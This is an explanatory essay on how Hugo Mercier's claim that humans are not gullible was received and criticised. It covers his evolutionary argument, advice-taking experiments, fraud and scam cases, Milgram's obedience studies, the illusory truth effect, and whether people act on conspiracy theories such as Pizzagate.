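# Reception and criticism of Hugo Mercier's claim that humans are not gullible

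## What does Mercier claim, and how was his book received?

Hugo Mercier is a French cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris who studies how people reason and how they judge what others tell them. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much harder to fool than most scholars have supposed. Gullibility, in this debate, means accepting what others say without adequate checks, and so easily ending up with false or harmful beliefs. Mercier thinks people have mental mechanisms for checking what they are told, and that these generally work well. This is why, he argues, propagandists, advertisers and preachers nearly always fail to change the minds of a large public. In his view, when people do go wrong, they more often reject something true than accept something false.

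He knows that this puts him in a minority. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he traced the view that people are gullible to ancient Greek critics of democracy, who expected the people to vote for the first demagogue who came along. Writers on the left later used the idea to explain why the oppressed do not revolt, arguing that they have absorbed the ideology of the classes above them.

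The book grew out of arguments with doubters. *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), which Mercier wrote with Sperber, Clément and four other colleagues, examined how people guard against misinformation. According to Timandra Harkness's (2020) review in the magazine UnHerd, people who heard the idea kept citing flat-earthers and Nazi voters as counterexamples, and each time Mercier went away to see whether the example refuted his case. Mercier's *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), a review article in a psychology journal, set out the evidence he had gathered, and the book followed three years later. He still held this view in 2021, when he wrote in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* that vigilance makes people "largely immune to mass persuasion".

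### The evolutionary argument

Mercier starts from work on animal signals that Richard Dawkins and John Krebs published in 1978 and 1984. They argued that a system of communication lasts only if both senders and receivers benefit on average. Senders that gained nothing would evolve to stop sending, and receivers that were harmed by listening would evolve to ignore the signal. If early humans had believed whatever they heard, self-interested speakers would have exploited them, and selection would have favored people who listened less until nobody listened at all. Since humans listen to each other constantly and depend on it, Mercier concludes that they cannot have been so easy to exploit.

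Mercier's examples show that communication depends on receivers having some guarantee of honesty, and that shared interests are no substitute for one. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the jump is a reliable sign that the animal would outrun the dogs, and communication works between predator and prey. A human foetus and its mother share far more interests, yet the foetus has no reliable way to signal how much food it needs. Both bodies produce large amounts of hormones with opposing effects, and the mother ends up giving about as much food as she would have without them.

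Sperber and colleagues made the same point about human communication. Listeners want the truth, but speakers want to produce some effect, and a falsehood sometimes does that better. They thought the main danger came from speakers' interests and much less from speakers' ignorance, since other people are mistaken about as often as we are.

This is a good argument for a fairly modest conclusion, that listening must benefit people on average. Humans learn so much from talk that they could lose a great deal to liars and still benefit overall. The philosophy paper *In Trust We Trust* (2022) notes that people are worse at spotting deception than they think, yet trust survives. It concludes that trust must be discriminating enough to avoid widespread exploitation, which is a weaker claim than that exploitation is rare.

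The average also refers to the environment in which the mechanisms evolved. *Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, a paper on the newspaper press, sets out the evolutionary argument and then raises the worry that these evolved capacities may not suit present conditions, a problem called evolutionary mismatch. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, raised this objection with Mercier, using junk food as his example. Mercier agreed but played it down. He said that even with cheap calories everywhere, overweight people miss their target by only 10% or so, and he thinks people handle bad information about as well. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because people become overweight through small daily errors in one direction.

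### No arms race from a gullible start

Mercier suggests that our ancestors at first accepted little of what others communicated, and came to accept more as they got better at checking it. Many people imagine the opposite, an arms race in which our ancestors started out gullible and grew sceptical because liars took advantage of them. He compares humans with chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust those around them and generally ignore a human who points to where something is. His argument depends on the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans having been more like a chimpanzee in this respect, and he says plainly that nobody knows whether it was. He calls the mechanisms that evolved for this checking "open vigilance", which he told 80,000 Hours is a rebranding of epistemic vigilance.

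The two histories predict different effects of tiredness or distraction. If belief came first and doubt was added later, people too tired or distracted to doubt should believe more. If minds were closed to new claims first, those people should instead stop changing their minds, which according to Mercier is what the research shows.

The best-known evidence against this view comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. His team showed people sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the sentence was true or false. Some participants were distracted while the signal appeared. They later tended to remember the false sentences as true, as one would expect if the mind accepts first and corrects afterwards. Sperber and colleagues answered that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so nobody had a reason to spend effort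 on it. They cited a similar 2005 experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, which used sentences whose falsity would matter to a listener ("Patrick is a good father"), and in which the automatic acceptance disappeared. This is a strong reply, but people may well still let claims through when they do not care about them.

### How open vigilance works

The most basic part is plausibility checking, in which listeners compare a message with what they already believe. A report of an elephant in the backyard, for example, clashes with most of what people know about elephants and backyards. According to *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, a paper by Mercier and colleagues, the more a message clashes with listeners' beliefs, the more likely they are to reject it. On its own, this check would leave people stuck with their first opinions, but Mercier describes two ways around it.

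In experiments on argument, researchers give people small logical or mathematical problems that nearly everyone gets wrong but feels sure about. When the researchers then show them a sound demonstration of the right answer, people change their minds quite easily. Mercier told Upworthy Science, in *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, that children can already tell a very strong argument from a very weak one by age two and a half.

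The other is trust, which depends on competence and incentives. Competence covers access (a friend who saw our mutual acquaintance last week knows more about her than we do) and track record (the colleague who fixed the computer last time). Incentives can be short-term, which is why nobody believes even a brother who advises folding at poker, or long-term, as with relatives and close friends, who would lose a lot by misleading us. Mercier denies that any behavioural sign reliably gives liars away, so vigilance in his sense means asking who is speaking and what they stand to gain.

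### The length of the Nile

Psychologists have measured how far people move towards another person's opinion in a very simple setting. Suppose someone believes that the Nile is 5,000 miles long and then hears that another person, just as well informed, said 3,000. The "weight of advice" is the distance moved divided by the distance between the two estimates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

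Ignoring the other person's estimate gives 0, and adopting it gives 1. Splitting the difference, at 4,000 miles, gives 0.5. This is sensible when the two guesses are honest, independent and equally informed, because their errors partly cancel. Wiblin suggested that people do move about halfway, but Mercier corrected him, saying they move about a third of the way, which here would be to about 4,330 miles.

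*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a similar figure. People moved 37% of the way towards the advice when the experimenters described the adviser neutrally, 48% when the description suggested good advice and 32% when it suggested bad advice. These results are some evidence against the view that people defer too readily, but they only partly support Mercier. The descriptions shifted people in the right direction, but suggesting that the advice was bad lowered the figure by just five percentage points, less than one might expect from vigilant listeners.

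An obvious explanation for why people discount advice is that they know their own reasons but cannot see the other person's. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which Mercier co-wrote, tested this explanation. In the first experiment, 99 Americans estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers next to another participant's and could revise it. On the sixth question, the researchers showed an arbitrary number as the participant's own answer and presented the participant's real answer as the advice. Afterwards 23% said that they had noticed. The others leaned towards the number they took to be theirs, although any reasons they had originally had supported the "advice". In another experiment, time pressure did not weaken the effect, which makes it unlikely that people were inventing new reasons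 on the spot.

Trouche and colleagues tentatively proposed that humans evolved to discount what others tell them unless they trust the source or hear a convincing argument. Their case depends a good deal on the failure of rival explanations. A less flattering interpretation of the result is that people favour any number presented as their own, even one that an experimenter made up.

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports a set of experiments from 2026 in which advice made people more accurate, and they gave more weight to better advisers. But they still overweighted their own judgement, even with feedback on every trial, and so left an average of 13% in possible accuracy gains unrealised. The advice experiments therefore support Mercier's claim that people err towards stubbornness. They are much weaker evidence that people resist liars, since nobody in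 them had anything to gain by lying.

### Three claims that can come apart

Mercier's book contains three claims that are easy to run together, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

Mercier's most general claim is that people are not gullible by nature. Evidence that listeners accept messages regardless of the cues would count against it, for example if they believed implausible claims from untrustworthy strangers who offered no argument, or believed more when tired. Gilbert's result looked like such evidence until the follow-up. Popular false beliefs are a poor test because of how Mercier counts them. He points out that vaccine sceptics and believers in election fraud have all heard the correct version somewhere, so they have also rejected a truth. That is fair, but they have also accepted a falsehood, and if every such case counts as excessive suspicion, gullibility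 becomes very hard to observe.

Mercier also holds that deception seldom succeeds. Testing this claim requires knowing how often people who try to deceive others get what they want, including those who fake the signs of competence and goodwill that people use to decide whom to trust. Single stories, such as Mercier's account at the start of the book of giving twenty euros to a man posing as a hospital doctor, can't settle the question. William Buckner, in his *Book Review* for the blog Traditions of Conflict, agrees that people are not intrinsically gullible but denies that successful deception is rare.

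Mercier also says that mass persuasion, the attempt to change many people's minds at once, mostly fails. Open vigilance gives him a reason to expect this. A person looking at a subway poster knows nothing about the advertiser's competence, suspects a conflict of interest and has no time for an argument. They can only check whether the message is plausible, so the poster appeals mainly to people who already half agreed. To refute the claim, a study would need to show that a campaign shifted people who did not already lean its way, compared with similar people it did not reach.

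Deception could be common even if mass persuasion fails, because a swindler who works face to face can build trust and answer objections, unlike a poster. A successful propaganda campaign would not prove that people are gullible either, because a government that controlled every source its citizens had good reason to trust might mislead them even if their vigilance worked properly.

### Reception

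The publisher printed warm endorsements from well-known academics. The psychologist Steven Pinker called the harsh verdict on human rationality "premature and exaggerated", and the psychologist Paul Bloom wrote that claims of widespread irrationality "have little empirical support". The anthropologist Pascal Boyer said that Mercier had demolished a cherished belief, and the philosopher Gloria Origgi dismissed the idea of general gullibility as "fake wisdom". Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and Origgi is not independent of Mercier, since she works at his institute and co-wrote the 2010 paper. Still, the endorsements show that senior people in the field thought the thesis respectable.

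Press reviewers also mostly liked the book. On his page for it, Mercier quotes Barbara Kiser of *Nature*, who found it "bracing", and Nic Fleming of *New Scientist*, who thought its case was strong. The linguist Nick Enfield recommended it on Five Books as a corrective to received knowledge. Karen Koenig, in the New York Journal of Books, praised the breadth of the research but warned that lay readers might struggle to follow the argument through so many studies.

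Reviews also appeared in scholarly journals, by Andreas Jungherr (2020) in *The International Journal of Press/Politics* and Mark Rapala (2020) in the *International Social Science Review*. Edison Otero Bello reviewed the book in Spanish, and his abstract emphasizes the many centuries of philosophical and political writing that Mercier disputes. Researchers have since cited the book to represent one side of an open dispute. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by AI language models, cites Mercier for the view that people are "rational and canny" and contrasts this with the view that they are credulous and easy to exploit.

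Two of the friendly reviewers raised substantive objections. In *The evolution of trust*, for the magazine strategy+business, Daniel Akst objected to Mercier treating religious dogma and scientific knowledge as beliefs that people keep apart from the rest of their thinking and that have little effect on what they do. Akst argued that such beliefs have shaped laws, customs and whole societies, however shallowly each person holds them.

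In a 2022 post on the blog Darwinian Business, Max Beilby found the book persuasive in general but doubted that Russian state propaganda was as weak as Mercier claimed. A month after the invasion of Ukraine, researchers found wide support for the war among Russians, using indirect questions that let people reveal a view without openly stating it. Beilby admitted that one could read the result either way, but he did not think Mercier had explained where the Russians who saw the West as the aggressor got that idea.

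## If people are not gullible, why do fraud and useless remedies succeed?

In a 2020 review for Traditions of Conflict, William Buckner argues that Mercier makes deception sound much harder than it is. Mercier writes that changing people's minds takes years of trust, proven expertise and good arguments. Buckner answers that people also respond to the mere appearance of knowledge, power or status, which a swindler can create quickly.

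### The false doctor

The man who took twenty euros from Mercier was middle-aged and looked respectable. He said he was a doctor at the local hospital, had lost his wallet and urgently needed a cab. He gave Mercier a business card and promised that his secretary would wire the money back, but neither the doctor nor the secretary existed.

Mercier compares his own mistake, lending twenty euros to a man who claimed to be a doctor, to the trick used by Samuel Thompson, the original "con man", who worked in New York and Philadelphia around 1850. Thompson would greet strangers as if he knew them, complain that people no longer trusted each other, and bet that they wouldn't trust him with their watch. Some handed it over and never saw him again. Mercier says they may not have fully believed Thompson, but he looked like a gentleman and they feared a scene. Mercier gave in for similar reasons. Lending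 the money was sensible if the man really was a doctor, and Mercier could only reject that premise by calling him a fraud to his face.

Buckner thinks this explanation shows why deception is common. Every society has conventions that people are reluctant to challenge because they could lose status, and also has some people willing to take advantage of this reluctance.

The two agree on how the trick works but disagree about how often it happens, and neither offers a count. Mercier could reply that the trick depends on most self-described doctors being doctors, because people would stop paying if false ones were everywhere. That limits fraud as a share of encounters, but it limits the number of victims much less. A false doctor who tried fifty passers-by a day and fooled two would fail 96% of the time and still fool more than seven hundred people a year.

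Mercier also plays down deceit by arguing that careless speakers are a bigger danger than liars. A liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent with what the listener knows, whereas negligence takes no effort. His example is a used-car salesman who says he doesn't know of any accident. The salesman may be lying, or he may never have checked, and the buyer gets a bad car either way. Buckner answers that a salesman who knows which cars have crashed has an advantage over one who doesn't, because he can adjust what he says about each car. Mercier is probably right that the difference matters little to the buyer, but if so, it is little reassurance that few misleading statements are deliberate.

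Buckner also argues that plausibility checking can help deceivers. If people reject messages that clash with what they already think, they should be easy to win over with messages that fit. A deceiver can therefore look for people whose existing beliefs or desires suit the message.

Buckner even suspects that vigilance has made deception more elaborate. The anthropologist Manvir Singh proposed in 2017 that shamanism developed as a set of practices for convincing observers that shamans can influence uncontrollable events. Shamans do this by seeming not quite human, and because they compete with each other, their performances escalate. Singh, like Mercier, rejects the idea that the audience is simply credulous. On Buckner's reading, shamans need a good show because people are hard to convince. Mercier objected to the idea of an arms race because it assumes that people started out gullible,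 but this version doesn't need that assumption.

The word "deception" may be too strong for some of these cases. Buckner cites the Mande blacksmith clans of West Africa, who encourage others to believe in their occult powers, and this belief keeps outsiders from taking up the trade. According to the anthropologist Patrick McNaughton, the smiths generally believe in these powers themselves. They benefit from spreading a false belief, but most of them are apparently not lying.

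Finally, Buckner argues that Mercier's evidence that modern advertising and state propaganda fail reveals little about how well people evolved to deceive each other in small groups, because humans did not evolve among competing strangers with mass media.

### Wiblin's counterexamples

Before interviewing Mercier for 80,000 Hours in 2024, Rob Wiblin looked for hard cases for Mercier's claim. He wanted beliefs that a meaningful number of people accept and act on to their own detriment, and that a sensible person could find to be probably false after a couple of hours of research. The requirement that people act to their own detriment matters most, because it rules out beliefs that people profess but do little about.

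One case was day trading, in which amateurs buy and sell shares from home, often within hours or days. Wiblin had seen studies suggesting that 90% or more of them lose money over the medium run. Mercier replied that this is a form of gambling, and that nobody has to talk people into it. He said they hear true stories about someone who made millions, but seldom hear about a $10,000 loss because it makes a dull story. Wiblin objected that gambling machines seem to exploit a bug in the human brain, which is manipulation even if it isn't persuasion. Mercier agreed, but said the machines manipulate different mechanisms from the ones his book covers.

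This is a fair reply about people who love to gamble, since they needn't have believed anything they were told. It is weaker for people who expect to win. Mercier himself says they get that idea partly from one-sided stories, and a vigilant listener would wonder why they hear so little from people who lost. Wiblin noted that people with exceptional judgement would correct for this. He guessed that most people do, and that perhaps one in twenty gets into trouble.

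Multilevel marketing is harder for Mercier to explain. Members sell products to people they know and recruit friends as sellers, taking a cut of the friends' sales. The number of sellers grows much faster than the number of customers, so according to Wiblin only the first few percent of members can hope to profit. Mercier said he did not know the data but supposed that many members like selling things and lose little. He said he would be surprised if the schemes were terrible for millions of people. Wiblin agreed that most members drop out after a modest loss.

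When a friend draws someone into a scheme, Mercier can't say that nobody persuaded them. Wiblin suggested that such schemes exploit a trust that is sound in other settings, and Mercier said that sounded right. The friend may be sincere, in which case asking about motives won't help, and the listener has to notice that the friend hasn't done the calculations. The same recruiter may also have persuaded several of the listener's friends. When Wiblin asked for a consistent weakness in open vigilance, Mercier said that people can fail to notice that several informants all rely on one source. He added that in experiments such chains of imitation tend to break, because some people are stubborn enough to ignore everyone else.

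Mercier was not sure why astrology succeeded, but he guessed that early astrologers impressed people because they could correctly predict where Mars would be in two weeks. Divination may also have helped groups settle disputes, much as a coin toss does. He thinks most people today treat horoscopes as entertainment, and that those who consult one over a serious decision are often torn anyway, so a random answer makes things no worse. He had no figures, but he seems likely to be right when he says he would be shocked if many people left a partner they loved because of a horoscope.

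In his book, Mercier asked readers to explain why the French believe so strongly in homoeopathy, and by 2024 he still had no great explanation, only partial ones. Sick people want to do something, and homoeopathy is painless and fairly cheap. Most Western users of alternative medicine also take conventional medicine when they need it. Colds go away by themselves, so patients credit whatever they took. Mercier pointed out that holy water will therefore seem to cure a cold, though it will never seem to repair a computer. Putting up with nastier treatments, such as bloodletting, may show others that the patient isn't faking.

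Mercier argues that every culture has useless remedies, so the demand for them must come before the marketing. Marketing would then affect only which remedy people choose.

But someone with a bad back who looks for help still has to decide whether to believe the person selling the cure, and demand doesn't explain why they believe it. So "nobody persuaded them" answers the objection for gambling, but for remedies it narrows Mercier's claim. It supports only the view that people are hard to talk into things they didn't already want, not his original view that they are hard to fool. Fraud can still succeed under the narrower claim, since plenty of people already want health and money.

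### Scams that look too silly to work

Romance fraud, which exploits the wish for love, meets Wiblin's requirements better than astrology does, because the victims lose a lot and a quick check can often expose the lie. Levy (2025), in *Betting on Scams*, treats such frauds as a puzzle for anyone who, like him, thinks vigilance mostly works.

His main example is a woman called Eve, who met "Michael" on a dating app when she was lonely and in poor health. Michael said he was a soldier the UN had posted to South Sudan. He sent a picture of a rusty box full of gold bars and asked for £5,000 to ship them to England. Eve didn't send that, but she repeatedly sent smaller sums, including £1,200 towards his travel. Later, supposed kidnappers demanded about £10,000 for his life. Eve realised she had been deceived only after she went to the police, who ran a reverse image search on his photos.

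One explanation, which Levy takes from a 2012 paper by Herley, is that a silly story helps fraudsters filter their targets. Sending a million messages costs nothing, but talking to the people who reply takes time. An absurd opening puts off everyone who would back out later and leaves the few who might pay. This fits Mercier's view that the average person is not gullible, but it also shows that fraudsters don't need to fool the average person.

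Levy thinks there are too many scammers for the very credulous alone to support. He proposes that many victims never fully believe the story but are betting that it is true. People don't normally stake thousands on a long shot, but a lottery ticket pays off only in the future, whereas Eve could immediately enjoy the thought that Michael loved her, and each payment helped sustain that thought. Levy suggests an experiment in which a partner who sometimes lies tells gamblers that they have already won and that the money is in a hidden pot. If Levy is right, people should stake more on this than on the turn of a card with the same odds.

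The idea is ingenious, but Eve is an awkward example of it. Someone who reports a kidnapping to the police presumably believes that someone needs rescuing. Levy dismisses the simpler explanation, that Eve's vigilance failed, because the fraud lasted for weeks and she had many chances to reconsider. But time to think may not help much if the victim is isolated and hears mostly from the fraudster. Even if Levy is right, the defence is weak, because a victim who bets her savings on a lie without believing it loses them just as a believer would.

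Mercier also discusses Charlotte Cowles, a financial journalist who put $50,000 in a shoe box and handed it to a stranger. Scammers had kept her on the phone for nearly five hours, starting with a plausible story about identity theft. She told one of them that she did not believe he was from the CIA. Mercier holds that tired people stop changing their minds, and Cowles may have paid without changing hers.

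### Milgram's obedience experiments

The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied that kind of compliance at Yale in the 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. In the best-known version, about two thirds of participants continued to the highest voltage, even though the learner had complained of heart problems and then fallen silent.

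Mercier told 80,000 Hours that the usual figure for full obedience in Milgram's shock experiments, which he put at about 60%, is probably quite inflated. Many participants said afterwards that they had suspected something, and they were the most likely to continue to the final shock. Among those with no doubts, only about a quarter did, according to Wiblin's summary of the book. Participants also resisted plain orders, as Harkness noted in her review, and responded better to explanations of why continuing was necessary for science. Mercier concludes that they were trusting a prestigious institution that would normally deserve their trust. He still finds the results interesting, because many people carried on while visibly distressed.

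Part of this has good support. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) describes a reanalysis of 656 questionnaires by the historian Gina Perry and colleagues. They found that 56% of participants had refused to continue at some point, and people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to refuse.

The psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris reexamined Milgram's data and reached the opposite conclusion. In their Scientific American article *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they write that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that those who obeyed and those who disobeyed reported very similar levels of belief. They also count 20 replications around the world, some closer to the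 original than others.

Some of the disagreement may come down to who counts as a believer. Milgram said that 75% of participants believed in the set-up, while Perry puts it at about half, according to Gizmodo. Judging by Perry's questionnaires, 44% obeyed to the end. If 75% believed and only a quarter of them obeyed, practically every doubter must have obeyed to bring the total to 44%, which is implausible. If half believed, the share of doubters who obeyed falls to about 63%, which is quite possible. So Mercier's figure of a quarter makes sense only on a strict count of believers. Perry herself estimates that about a third of people would turn up the shocks even if they believed they were real.

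The bigger problem is that Milgram asked about belief after telling participants that the shocks were fake. By then, anyone who had gone up to the highest shock had a good reason to remember having doubts. The same worry applies to the recorded interviews that Hollander and Turowetz studied, which took place straight after the sessions. The Psychologist reported that most of the 46 obedient participants in those recordings doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed, and just under 60% said at least once that they had been following instructions.

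Recordings of the sessions avoid this problem and raise a difficulty for Mercier. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked whether obedient participants had followed the instructions for the memory test. They coded 136 sessions. Robbins explains in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that people who kept giving shocks had stopped following the full procedure. Some, for instance, flipped the switch without first announcing the voltage. If they carried on because they trusted the science, one would expect them to follow the procedure more carefully, though stress could also explain the lapses.

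Both sides tend to treat Milgram's experiment as evidence about obedience, but it was also a deception. If Niemi and her colleagues are right, a white coat and a famous university fooled most of the participants, much as a business card fooled Mercier.

### Belief as the default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory that people normally assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. In *When to believe lies*, Levine presents this as a good tradeoff because it lets people learn from each other and cooperate, even though it leaves them open to deception.

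Philosophers have used research on lie detection to argue against epistemic vigilance. Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony*, argues that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and that listeners' checks contribute much less. Shieber (2023), in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, goes further, arguing that the theory of vigilance cannot be true because more than fifty years of research show that people are poor judges of deception, honesty and competence. He suggests that people pay more attention to a speaker's status than to the speaker's truthfulness.

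Mercier can accept the findings on lying, since he never claimed that people can tell from someone's face that they are lying. The finding on competence is a bigger problem for him, because his account of trust relies on people being able to judge competence. Shieber's suggestion about status fits Samuel Thompson's victims rather well.

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. If plausibility checking works, this should not happen with obviously false statements. Lisa Fazio, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tested this in a study described in Scientific American's *I Heard It Before, So It Must Be True*. They asked 503 participants to judge 80 statements that ranged from definitely true to definitely false, such as "Elephants weigh less than ants". Repetition raised belief across the whole range, although the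 increase was largest for ambiguous statements. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a perfect square?*, also found an effect for highly implausible statements. But Aktepe and Heck, in *Modeling the Link between the Plausibility of Statements and the Illusory Truth Effect*, describe the evidence on such statements as conflicting, and a slightly higher rating does not mean that anyone came to believe them.

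In some experiments, people absorb information even when it is labelled false. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) mixed true and false statements into coherent stories and distracted half of the participants. Both groups later misremembered false statements as true and let them affect their judgements. This counts against Gilbert's theory, which attributes such errors to distraction, and also against Mercier's claim, because a clear "false" label is about as strong a cue as a listener could get.

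Mercier's general answer to results like these is that people check less when little is at stake, which is also how Sperber and colleagues answered Gilbert. Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2024), in *The Achilles' heel of the truth bias?*, tested this idea in a laboratory experiment with 72 people and an online one with 284. Participants again misremembered labelled falsehoods as true, but significantly less so when they had a high personal stake. Earlier studies had found no reduction in the bias when people were held accountable for their judgements or when the participants were professional judges.

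This is probably the best experimental support for Mercier's answer, but it is of limited help in explaining fraud. Fraudsters seldom begin by asking for money. Michael began by chatting on a dating app, and Cowles's callers began by offering to help with a stolen identity. By the time the stakes were obvious, both women had accepted much of the story.

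## Do people act on the conspiracy theories they say they believe?

Unlike fraud victims, who lose money because they act on what someone told them, most people who say they believe a conspiracy theory seem to do very little about it. Much of Mercier's defence depends on this. He accepts that many people hold strange and false beliefs, but he thinks they usually hold them in a way that barely affects what they do.

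### Two ways of believing

Mercier takes this idea from Dan Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist and the first author on the 2010 paper on epistemic vigilance. Sperber's *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997) starts with a mouse that registers an approaching cat and flees. He argues that people, like the mouse, have a mental "data-base" whose contents they automatically treat as fact. He calls these contents intuitive beliefs. People use them freely as premises when they reason or plan, and needn't know how they came to believe them.

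People can also think about statements as statements. Someone may have a statement in their data-base only as part of a larger thought that vouches for it, such as "my teacher, who knows about these things, says that...". In that case, they believe the statement reflectively. Sperber imagines a boy, Bob, whose Sunday school teacher tells him that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. Bob trusts her and will sincerely repeat the claim, but he only vaguely understands it. His data-base contains the thought that the claim must be true, whatever it means.

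People can therefore hold a reflective belief without having thought hard about it. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that they can also hold reflective beliefs just as strongly as intuitive ones. He is sure that the Earth is spinning at great speed, but he doesn't feel carsick. But if his wife tells him that she will be at home tonight, he acts as if he had seen it for himself. In his version of the distinction, intuitive beliefs come from perception or simple testimony and guide behaviour, while reflective beliefs are "largely divorced from our behaviour". This puts more weight on behaviour than Sperber's definition does.

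Mercier's main example contrasts two people who believe in a conspiracy. An employee who has seen her boss shredding documents and has good evidence of a serious crime will probably be frightened and keep quiet, or at most contact a journalist anonymously. The other person says in public that the CIA is all-powerful and evil and organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, but shows no fear that it will kill him for saying so. Wiblin added the book's example of people in Pakistan, who know that their intelligence services commit crimes and don't hold conferences about it. Mercier concludes that the more loudly and widely people accuse an institution that is still powerful, the less likely the accusation is to be true.

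The two people also differ in their circumstances. The employee is a witness whom her boss could easily identify. The man who accuses the CIA could believe his accusation in the ordinary way and still feel safe, if he reasons that the agency ignores people like him or that killing him would only prove him right.

### What believers gain

Mercier thinks reflective beliefs often benefit the people who hold them. He suggests that conspiracy theorists tend to feel they have less status than they deserve. They would like to influence what others think, as journalists and researchers do, and having their own theory lets them appear to know more than the experts. A journalist who had studied followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, told Mercier that their excitement at finding new "evidence" was much like his own when a story came together.

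Professing an outrageous belief can also prove loyalty. Mercier calls this "burning bridges", a term he credits to Pascal Boyer. A newcomer to a group who says something offensive or absurd enough will lose the trust of everyone outside it, including family and former colleagues. The group can then rely on the newcomer, who has nowhere else to go. Mercier gives a similar explanation for a North Korean official's claim that Kim Jong Un could teleport, using the political scientist Xavier Marquez's idea of "flattery inflation". Everyone around a dictator praises him, so courtiers who want to stand out have to say things that make them look ridiculous even to other courtiers. Mercier is fairly sure that people who say Kim can teleport would be shocked to see him do it.

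Mercier admits that these explanations are hypothetical. They also fit awkwardly with his claim that reflective beliefs do their holders little harm, because burning bridges works only if the believer gives up something important. A recruit who loses his family over a belief has suffered a serious loss, even if he never acts on the belief in any other way. Mercier could reply that the recruit values his new friends more, which may be true of lonely people.

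### Pizzagate

During the 2016 American presidential election, a rumour spread that senior Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a pizzeria in Washington, D.C. The evidence was that leaked party emails mentioned "cheese pizza", which has the same initials as "child pornography". According to Levy, about a third of Americans said at the rumour's height that it was definitely or probably true.

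One Pizzagate believer, Edgar Maddison Welch, drove to Washington with assault weapons, threatened the pizzeria's staff and shot open a door that he thought led to the dungeon but that led to a computer closet. Another believer left the pizzeria a bad review, which endorsed the theory and mentioned that he had brought his children. Mercier told Upworthy Science that trying to free the victims would be the moral and rational thing to do if one really believed the story. Only Welch did so, while most people "just left one-star reviews".

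A 2022 article in The Conversation applies Mercier's distinction to the two men. It classifies Welch's belief as intuitive because he acted on it, and the reviewer's as reflective because it did not change what he did. But if a belief counts as intuitive whenever someone acts on it, then reflective beliefs can never lead to violence by definition, and no number of attacks on the pizzeria would count against the claim that reflective beliefs rarely guide action. The claim would then not help us judge how dangerous conspiracy theories are.

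To avoid circular reasoning, Mercier needs a way to tell, before someone acts, which kind of belief they have. His own account suggests looking at where the belief came from. Welch had seen nothing himself and had picked up the story from others, so by this test his belief was no more intuitive than the reviewer's. The test makes Mercier's claim a real prediction, and Welch is a counterexample to it. But one counterexample among millions of believers only slightly weakens a claim that people rarely act on such beliefs.

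Intuitive and reflective beliefs can both come from testimony, so their origin doesn't cleanly separate them. In another of Sperber's examples, a railway employee tells a traveller that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45. The traveller remembers that the employee said so, and probably also stores the departure time as a plain fact. He then believes the same thing both reflectively and intuitively. Sperber concludes that the two kinds of belief differ in how the mind records them, and not necessarily in their content.

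His strongest argument that some beliefs stay reflective is that people can't store a claim as plain fact if they only half understand it. This argument works for the Trinity, but anyone can understand the claim that children are locked in a basement. A listener who trusted the source could store that claim as plain fact, just as the traveller did with the train time.

In *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, a post on the website Cognition and Culture, Sperber distinguishes intuitive from reflective beliefs by whether people are aware of their reasons. People experience an intuitive belief as plain knowledge, generally without being aware of any reasons for it. Researchers could ask believers why they accept a theory, and measure how much it frightens them and how readily they draw conclusions from it, before finding out who acts on it. By Sperber's standard,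 those who cite the code words in the emails believe reflectively, and Welch may well have been one of them.

Even this would not show that reflective beliefs are harmless. Sperber's standard examples of reflective beliefs are scientific, and people build power stations and perform operations based on science. Something other than reflectiveness must therefore explain why the reviewer took his children to lunch.

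### Perhaps they never believed it

Many of these people may not believe the theory at all. In *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, Levy replies to Joseph Sommer, and both deny that there are two kinds of belief. Sommer points out that believers may live far from the pizzeria or think a rescue too dangerous, but Levy finds this insufficient. If the polls were right, several hundred thousand believers lived within an easy drive of Washington, thousands of them owned guns and some were police officers. Levy thinks some of them would surely have organised a rescue.

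Levy's main explanation is that people give pollsters insincere answers. Lopez and Hillygus (2018) judged that 55% of those who said they believed in Pizzagate were probably insincere. Levy and his colleagues asked people about an invented theory that the Canadian army is breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of 1,044 participants, 104 endorsed it. Among those who did, 68% also called man-made global warming a hoax, compared with 14% of the others.

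Some insincere answers are jokes and others express support for a side. Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at the Obama and Trump inaugurations and asked which crowd was bigger. Levy (2024) reports in *Believing in Shmeliefs* that 15% of Trump voters chose the Trump crowd, which was plainly smaller. He adds that many respondents have no opinion until asked and make one up on the spot. He suggests that others get so absorbed in an exciting fantasy that they mistake it for a belief.

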